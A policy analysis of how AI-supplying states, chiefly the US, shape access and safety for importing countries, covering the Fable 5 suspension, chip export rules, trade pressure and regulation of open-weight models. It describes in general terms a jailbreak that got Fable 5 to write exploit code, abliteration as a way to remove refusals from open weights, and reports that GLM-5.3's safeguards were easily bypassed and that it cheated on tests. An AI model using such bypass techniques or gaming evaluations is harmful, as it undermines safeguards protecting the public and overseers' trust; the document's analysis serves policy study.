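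The department has not softened its position. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said many of the department's suppliers develop weapons, so the department could not depend on a product whose terms forbid that work. He described the terms more broadly than Judge Lin, whose order mentions only the two bans. He also said the department no longer used Claude for "war activities".

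Even if Anthropic wins, its ban on mass surveillance will protect only Americans. The policy for Claude Gov allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, so a person in Nairobi or Lyon could not rely on it. OpenAI's published rule against mass surveillance is not limited by nationality, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, interprets and enforces its own rule.

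## How states that supply AI influence those that import it

The US government can stop an American developer from serving foreigners. In June 2026 it used this power against two of Anthropic's models, and it has long restricted exports of advanced chips. It can also influence who gets early access to a new model, and it can demand changes to foreign rules in trade talks.

A supplier state's influence depends on how hard its products are to replace, whereas the Brussels effect depends on the size of the European market. Kenya, for example, has little power as a customer over a Californian developer, but the US government could cut Kenyan users off from that developer's products overnight.

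### The launch and shutdown of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of vetted organisations a second product, Claude Mythos 5, for defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both products run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including filters, known as classifiers, that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Less than three months before the release, the company had thought that no existing safeguards were good enough to release a model in this class publicly, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

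On 12 June, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from accessing two of its models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive covered foreign nationals both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Checking location would not have been enough, because a French engineer in Boston would have passed.

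Customers could switch to Anthropic's older, weaker models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which were still available. Some first had to find out where they were using Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to search their sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents, because some software switches to a developer's newest model automatically.

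### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

The administration feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* instead linked the directive to a jailbreak posted on X on 10 June. The Amazon explanation is better supported, because it comes from Anthropic's later account and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also cites reports that an American company had alerted senior officials.

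Anthropic objected that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It tried the exploit on eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no frontier developer could release anything. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a process with clear rules and technical evidence.

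Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only the reported technique. Officials who saw one bypass three days after the launch could not know whether a worse one would follow. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) sets out the case for the government to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. Waiting risks harm that nobody can undo, such as an attack on a hospital, whereas a developer can restore a suspended model within weeks.

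However, the shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from the people using it to find and repair vulnerabilities. A jailbreak of Fable 5 is a weak reason to shut down Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to vetted partners. Including Mythos 5 makes more sense if officials were also worried about foreigners having its capabilities at all.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

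The directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for the order, which also applied to civilians in Canada.

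Anthropic also probably isn't exporting anything when a foreigner uses Fable 5. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a chatbot is probably not a "release", because the user gets answers without seeing the weights or source code. According to Mayer Brown, BIS took a similar view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power.

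The government could reply that access lets a rival copy the model through distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review answers that engineers can sometimes work out an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet showing that version to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export. The comparison is convincing for ordinary users, but it doesn't cover employees who handle the weights, since they have access to the technology itself.

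Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on the directive. Tech Policy Press considered the legal instrument and the precedent more important than the jailbreak. Without a ruling, Commerce could send a similar letter to another developer.

### What Anthropic promised for the return

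On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

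The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

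Anthropic also promised to give the US government early access to any future model that advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, give staff and computing power to joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low for added capability if Anthropic's tests are right. The government had no agreed scale of this kind when it issued the directive.

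According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government shut down a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly. Their opinion might have made a shorter or narrower suspension possible.

### One government's decision for every user

The new classifier applies to everyone who uses Fable 5. A programmer in Nairobi may get a weaker answer to a harmless question because of an agreement between a Californian company and officials in Washington. The classifier may also make her safer by stopping attackers from using Fable 5 against her bank. Her government had no say in how to balance the weaker answers against the added safety.

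EU rules can also affect people in an importing state without their government's consent, but a company can read those rules before it launches a product. The June directive came without warning and did not say what test Fable 5 had to pass. The main advantage of such a directive is speed, which matters if a real danger appears within days. But a developer cannot build a model to meet a requirement it learns about after release.

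The EU had no equivalent way to bring Fable 5 back. The AI Office can restrict a model or fine its provider, but it can't make an American company supply Europeans against American orders. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article on the dispute, predicts that such episodes will encourage countries to build their own frontier models or find less restrictive suppliers. If the new suppliers had weaker safeguards, the American directive would have increased the danger it was meant to reduce.

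### Who gets the most capable cyber models

Anthropic had restricted access before the government did. In April 2026 it gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, only to selected companies and public bodies through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar tool. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview completed expert-level cyber tasks more than 70% of the time, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS.

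Such a programme can protect people outside it. If Apple finds and fixes a fault in its phone software, a user in Kenya gets the fix with the next update. But Apple will not examine a Kenyan bank's own payment system. That system remains exposed if attackers later get a similar model, unless the bank or its government also gets access.

CEPS writes that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, spent weeks petitioning Anthropic for a place in Glasswing, while Amazon, Apple and Nvidia were among the early participants. Anthropic had admitted the agency by mid-June. CEPS does not explain the delay, and Anthropic may have had good reasons to add partners slowly, since each one adds a place from which someone could steal access. CEPS is mainly concerned that a European public body had to ask a private American company for permission to examine a threat to European infrastructure.

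The June directive applied to ENISA despite its membership, because it barred every foreign user of Mythos 5 regardless of purpose. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on when its international partners would regain access to Mythos 5, which American organisations had already been using again for four days.

The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at first, DW reported. OpenAI shared the partners' names with the government and called the arrangement a short-term step. It released the models more widely in July. The executive order of 2 June describes cooperation on new models as voluntary, but OpenAI had a strong reason to agree because Fable 5 had just become unavailable.

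### Limits based on who owns the customer

Developers also exclude customers based on who owns them. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places where it does not offer its services, such as China. The ban applies wherever the customer operates, so a Chinese group may not use Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore.

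The US government uses a similar test for chips. Its licence requirement covers companies headquartered in China and their subsidiaries anywhere in the world. BIS confirmed this in guidance on 31 May 2026 (Tolomia, 2026).

Ownership is easier to check than nationality. A developer can look up a business customer's parent company once, when they sign the contract, but a nationality rule requires the developer to know the citizenship of every employee who uses the model. An ownership test would exclude a Singaporean engineer at a Chinese-owned company but not a Chinese citizen at a German company, while the June directive would have barred both from using Fable 5.

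Both kinds of limit are crude safeguards. They can keep a model from a foreign competitor or an intelligence service that doesn't hide its identity, but they don't stop a criminal with an American passport. They also don't change what the model will do for the remaining customers.

### The chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule that aims to stop companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on chips they rent remotely. It took effect on 19 November. American law already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could rent time on the same chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example.

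A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another listed country. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there count as well. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". For one chip, this is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so

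1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750, citing TechCrunch.

That is little computing power for training a frontier model. Using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of their top speed, 760 of these chips perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would need a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach California's 10²⁶. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to fine-tune or run many models without the data centre needing a licence, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

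The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company could not avoid the limit by renting small amounts of computing power from several centres that share the work. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers computing power used to train or supply models for restricted companies. A Chinese company therefore could not hire a Singaporean contractor to train the model for it.

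Data centres must check who owns their customers. If a customer refuses to share this information, the supplier must assume that the customer intends a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also affects chips already abroad. An operator that was serving restricted companies above the limit has 90 days to get a licence.

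Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips because the US Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher risk that companies there will pass them on. American-owned companies in the five countries are exempt if their shipments are reported. A Malaysian data centre company therefore needs a licence that an American-owned competitor in Malaysia can avoid, so the rule favours American business as well as serving as a security measure.

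### Whether chips can come with safety conditions

The US already attaches security terms to the computing power it exports. Since January 2026 it has reviewed licence applications for sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, rather than presuming that it would refuse them. The conditions for this include tests by an independent laboratory in the United States, checks on customers and safeguards against remote access by others (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

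The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 offered advanced chips and models to countries and companies that accepted certain "safety and security mitigations", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg put it. Approved data centres would have had to meet basic security standards, according to Hogan Lovells (2025). The government never enforced the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it in November 2026, so nobody knows whether other countries would have accepted the terms.

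Current licence terms mostly concern who uses the chips. They do not require developers to test whether their models can help make a biological weapon or deceive their operators. A future licence could require this, for example by barring data centres from renting more than a set amount of computing power to developers without a published safety framework. This rule would reach developers in countries with no AI law of their own, and data centres could check for the framework when they check ownership.

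BIS might lack the legal power to go that far. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing power, and that it had supported the Remote Access Security Act to gain more authority. Foreign governments might also suspect that a safety condition was meant to protect American developers, particularly after an exemption for American-owned companies.

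The November rule also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on exports of closed models' weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The government therefore repealed the one published rule written for advanced models five months after it stopped foreigners from using Fable 5. To restrict another model, it will probably have to rely on individual letters again or write a new rule.

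### Trade agreements and threats

The chip rule also contains a trade threat. BIS says the US may restrict imports from a country that tolerates evasion, require licences for more chips, or lower the country's status in the export control system. Malaysia seems to have felt this kind of pressure already. Shortly before the rule was published, its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Washington had been complaining for some time about chips passing through Malaysia.

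A year earlier, in October 2025, Malaysia had signed a trade agreement promising to cooperate with American export controls, but it was still on the list of five countries.

The US and the EU also linked chips to security in a joint trade statement in August 2025. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt technology security requirements "in line with those of the United States". These requirements are meant to stop technology from leaking to other countries and do not cover how models behave. Both sides also promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", without saying whether the AI Act was one.

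Four days later Trump threatened extra tariffs and "Export restrictions on our Highly Protected Technology and Chips" against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative named European companies, including Mistral AI, that might face fees or restrictions if the EU continued to treat American companies unfairly.

Canada gave in to an earlier threat of this kind in June 2025, when it dropped its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The EU has been firmer. In 2026 the Commission continued to apply its digital rules to Google, Apple and American AI developers, and it delayed the rules for high-risk AI mainly because technical standards were late. South Korea promised in November 2025 that American companies would not face "unnecessary barriers" in its digital rules, but its AI Basic Act still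 took effect two months later. No AI safety rule has changed as clearly in response to American threats as Canada's tax did.

Some trade clauses could limit safety rules without any threat. The agreement between the US, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, forbids each government to demand a program's source code, or "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition of sale. A regulator may still demand the code for a specific investigation. The clause would probably prevent Mexico from inspecting the code of every chatbot before allowing it on the market, but it would not stop Mexico from requiring tests that need only the chatbot's ordinary interface. It is less clear whether a model's weights count as source code, because no programmer writes them.

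### What importing states can do

A country can adopt the rules of a larger bloc. Norway is outside the EU but adopts most of its single-market law through the European Economic Area, and in 2025 its government published a draft law to implement the AI Act. Norwegians would get the same legal protection as people in France, and developers would have reason to comply because they do not want to lose access to the European market, but Norway has no vote on the rules it accepts.

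The EU's AI Act can affect Kenyan companies even though Kenya can't join the European Economic Area. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) examines how this could happen in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. It applies the same business scenarios to all four countries, using laws and published documents.

An African company that sells a credit-scoring system to a European bank may have to document its data, test for accuracy and keep records, because the EU AI Act generally treats such systems as high-risk. If an African bank buys a system from a European vendor and uses the results only at home, that use does not bring the bank under the Act. An African company that only labels data for a European developer may have no direct role under the Act, but the developer may need information from it and can demand this in the contract.

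Okoro and Radeljić distinguish legal duties from what customers ask for. A European bank may demand test results and audit rights that the EU AI Act does not require its supplier to provide, and the supplier may agree in order to keep the contract. The Act does not say exactly when an output counts as "used" in the EU. For example, it is unclear whether a risk score produced in Nairobi counts if it appears on a dashboard that staff in Paris can open but never do.

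The study describes possible effects but does not measure how many companies have changed their systems. It also says the duties for high-risk systems start in August 2026, but those for credit scoring now start in December 2027. Its scenarios still show how unevenly the duties may protect people. A Nairobi company might test its credit-scoring system thoroughly for borrowers in Lyon and sell an untested one to a bank in Mombasa. Borrowers in Mombasa would benefit only if the company found it cheaper to sell the tested system in both cities.

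A government can also set conditions as a buyer, such as the local hosting in Abu Dhabi's agreements with OpenAI. It can ask for test results in its own language or for notice before a model changes, even if its parliament has passed no AI law. These terms protect only the services that the government buys, and a small customer may not get them. They also cannot override American export law. Under the November rule, advanced chips for the UAE need a licence unless only preapproved companies are involved, according to Holland & Knight.

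Building a domestic model gives a country more control over training and safeguards. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus with its weights, training data and code. Because the weights are public, no foreign government can shut the model off by ordering a company to withdraw it. But Apertus is far less capable than the frontier models, and its developers trained it on a supercomputer with Nvidia chips, so a successor may depend on American exports.

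Saudi Arabia uses both Chinese and American AI technology. The state oil company Aramco has run a model from China's DeepSeek in its own data centre, and Humain, a state-backed AI company, buys chips from Nvidia. Having two suppliers makes it harder for either to cut the country off, although their models may come with different safeguards, neither set designed for Saudi users. Chinese models with downloadable weights make this option affordable for poorer countries too. The US can still set conditions on what it supplies. When it approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced chips to Humain in November 2025, it required the company to meet strict security and reporting terms.

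## What regional rules can do about open-weight models

The oil company Aramco can keep running its DeepSeek model even if DeepSeek and the Chinese and US governments all want it to stop. DeepSeek published the model's weights, so Aramco has its own copy. Criminals can have copies too. No one controls all the copies, so a regulator can't order any one party to strengthen the safeguards in all of them.

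Suppose Wren's developer publishes Wren's weights. The file for a leading model is large but easy to copy. The Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The model has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, a common format, its weights take up 320 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

People who download a model's weights do not get the developer's filters, and they can remove the refusals trained into the model. In a method called abliteration, engineers compare the model's internal activity when it refuses a request with its activity when it answers one, then edit the weights to suppress the difference. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards at a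 few thousand dollars. Anyone who downloads the weights can also rename the model and sell it inside another product.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

Italians could use DeepSeek's web chatbot from November 2023, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations*, but the app appeared only on 15 January 2025. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted within two weeks. According to its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), it asked the two companies behind DeepSeek how they handled personal data. They replied that they had not entered the Italian market, that EU data protection law did not apply to them, and that they had removed the app from Italian app stores.

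The authority found that people who had already registered could still use the website, and concluded that DeepSeek was serving Italy after all. It ordered the companies to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected, among other things, that DeepSeek stored the data in China, had no representative in the EU and published its privacy policy only in English.

The order covered the service that DeepSeek runs. As CEPS notes, it did not mention the weights, which people could still download. This makes legal sense, because a company in Milan that runs DeepSeek on its own computers does not have to send any data to China.

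The data protection authority does not appear to have published a final decision since. Italy's competition authority opened a separate case in April 2025 because DeepSeek had not warned Italians clearly that its chatbot can invent facts. *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cordone, 2026) explains that the competition authority closed the case in December 2025 after DeepSeek promised a permanent warning in Italian, extra warnings on legal, medical and financial questions, and a translation of its terms of use.

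DeepSeek had therefore agreed to write warnings for Italian users, despite having denied that it was in the Italian market. A banner costs little, so this is only weak evidence that DeepSeek would accept an expensive safeguard. The banner also doesn't appear in downloaded copies of the model. DeepSeek also promised to reduce invented answers through better training. That could improve the weights of later models for everyone, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether the promise had caused the improvement.

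### Where a regulator can still act

The developer has the most control before release. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, delay publication or keep the weights to itself. A foreign regulator can rarely force it to take these steps, though the developer's home government can. The US can also slow down the next model by restricting chips. Z.ai has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Neither these steps nor chip restrictions change a model that people have already downloaded.

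Hosting sites such as Hugging Face distribute the weights. CEPS wants the EU to give these sites legal duties, which it calls the one tool Europe has not yet used. If Hugging Face removed a model, casual users and businesses would have more trouble finding an official copy, but other sites and file-sharing networks would still have it, and retrained versions would remain. About 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A site that removed the originals would have to decide what to do with these derivatives, many of which are harmless.

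A large open-weight model costs little to copy but a lot to run. An H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a 320-gigabyte model needs at least three of them just to hold the weights. Many users therefore run such models through a cloud company, which can filter requests, watch for abuse and cut customers off, much as the developer of a closed model does.

Cloud companies have published little about whether they test the models they host. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* found only one case in which a major provider publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, when Microsoft announced that it would host DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft's documentation now leaves customers to evaluate the safety of such models. The article, which favors a tougher American policy on China, notes that the Commerce Department could bar American firms from hosting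 Chinese models, as it banned Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. A ban would not affect companies with their own servers, cloud providers in other countries, or people running some smaller models on powerful home computers.

A business that builds a product on a downloaded model usually has an address and assets, so a regulator can reach it. A Milan company that sells a hiring tool will have to meet the AI Act's high-risk rules from December 2027 whether it uses Wren or DeepSeek. Wang and colleagues recommend this approach, with rules that cover the whole "risk chain" of a use rather than just the AI system. But the business has to know what it is using. The House Homeland Security Committee obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the developer of the coding tool Cursor, and found that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track.

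Public buyers can set conditions without a new law. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has agreed with the General Services Administration to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI, according to NIST. These conditions can also affect suppliers. For example, a voluntary NIST guideline on protecting information became a contract term for defence contractors, according to Just Security. Private customers can ignore such terms.

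All these measures work best on people who want to obey the law. In autumn 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks with a hacking tool that used a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. Stricter rules on the models that Korean banks may use would not have stopped the attack.

### What the AI Act requires of open-weight models

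The AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some duties, such as technical documentation. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose providers have the same duties as providers of closed models. Some Chinese models probably fall into this category. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the largest took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer cannot avoid the duties by giving the model away, because the Act covers both free and paid supply.

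Some of these duties are a poor fit for open-weight models. The provider must protect the model against theft, which makes little sense once anyone may download it. The provider must also report serious incidents, although it cannot see what people do with their copies. Testing the model and reducing its risks before release make much more sense.

A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there to keep documents and answer the AI Office's questions, but the developer still has to pay any fine. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Three per cent of that is about $3 million, so the maximum fine would be the Act's higher, fixed amount of €15 million. If Z.ai had no assets in Europe, the Commission would need help from Chinese authorities to collect the fine, and they would have little reason to give it.

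The AI Office may achieve more with measures that do not depend on the developer. It can download the weights and test them without the developer's permission, which it cannot do with a closed model. If the model proved dangerous, the office could order the provider to withdraw it from the European market and publish its reasons. The order would not be addressed to European cloud companies and business customers, but it would give them a strong incentive to drop the model, though private copies would keep working. Such an order is also a greater threat to a developer that sells paid services in Europe, as Alibaba's cloud business does, than to one that only publishes weights.

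### What American evaluators found

CAISI published its latest assessment of a Chinese model on 17 September 2026. CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks, according to Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

CAISI's July report on the previous version, GLM-5.2, gives detailed scores. For these tests, CAISI switched off the American models' filters to measure what the models could do at their best. The figures are percentages:

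| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | Not available | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

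The Chinese models almost match the American ones on exam questions but are far behind on long practical tasks. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The safeguards gave mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it when it worked as an agent.

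CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with their developers' filters switched on, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any filters that Z.ai may use in its service. This is the right comparison for somebody deciding whether to download GLM-5.2, but it is less fair as a comparison of the companies. CAISI acknowledges that testing Z.ai's own service might have given different results.

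### Whether CAISI can be neutral

CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American industry, so it has a reason to make Chinese models look weak or dangerous. The British results are the best available check on its findings. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested models on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, the same model CAISI had named.

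The two institutes are not fully independent of each other, since they jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached, on average, step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten runs, and its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack.

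Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3 and found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai had claimed a similar improvement. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a more modest result from the security firm Irregular. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, and the firm warned that the model might have memorised some answers.

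CAISI's published measurements therefore show no clear sign of bias. Political influence could more easily affect which models it tests and when it publishes. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls in the Just Security article that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. If an evaluator cannot publish on its own, the public may see its unbiased results only when they suit the government.

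Open weights help with this problem because a sceptic in Beijing or Nairobi can download GLM-5.2 and rerun the public tests. PortBench is private, which keeps developers from training on the answers but also prevents Z.ai from checking its score. This matters because Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI rated it well below Opus 4.6 on its own software test.

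### What Chinese developers test and publish

Chinese developers have the same conflict of interest as American ones when they test their own models, but they publish much less. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine large Chinese companies from 2021 to mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 (3.6%), nine of which had them by launch, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

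SemiAnalysis did not count general statements about safe training or credit smaller versions of a model with the main version's results. It warned that the companies may have done tests they did not publish. DeepSeek, for instance, describes safety evaluations, simulated attacks and internal risk management in a public document, but customers cannot learn from it how often a particular model gives dangerous advice.

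Z.ai was more open about GLM-5.3. On 14 August it announced that it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Vetted partners tested the model during that time. The company admitted in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber ability had developed faster than it expected.

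Western safety frameworks call for similar steps when a developer finds a dangerous capability. However, Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone modify them. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques usually got past the remaining safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so this finding needs support from others. Irregular's tests provide some, because GLM-5.3 refused nothing in them either.

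Z.ai also published a list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, but later removed it. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the company now says it will publish such findings through state databases. Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Officials in Beijing may therefore know far more about the faults of these models than the foreigners who run them.

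### How far open models trail closed ones

In late 2026, the best open-weight models are roughly half a year behind the best closed ones. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 in general ability. UK AISI estimates the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. However, it had tested only GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April.

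GLM-5.3 may since have caught up with a closed model in one skill. Fasano and colleagues consider it comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks, about five months after Anthropic announced that model. During those months, the organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The lag therefore gives defenders useful time if they have access to the closed model.

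Other estimates vary with the model and the test. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier in April, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at only about 3%. Both estimates can be true, because a percentage gap depends on how hard the test is. GLM-5.2 scored 4% lower than GPT-5.5 on science questions but 47% lower on ExploitBench.

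The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware projects that it could reach nine months because of the chip rules and better defences against distillation. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up.

### Whether open weights weaken safety or protect importers

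Open-weight models limit what a strict government can achieve by regulating closed ones. The US shut down Fable 5 over a jailbreak in June, but by September anyone could download GLM-5.3 and remove its safeguards. An attacker can use it from any country, so the EU's rules protect Europeans no better than those of the most permissive state with a capable developer. UK AISI points out that the release is also permanent.

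Open models can also make attacks cheaper. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not get as far.

Open-weight models also help defenders. A Kenyan bank that has no access to Mythos can use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in its own payment system. But an attacker with the same model still has an advantage, because the bank has to find and repair many flaws and the attacker needs only one.

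Open-weight models appeal to importing states mainly as protection against another shutdown like that of Fable 5. The National Law Review reported that at the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned of the damage if the US could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. An importer can also keep its data on its own computers, and the developer cannot change the model without notice.

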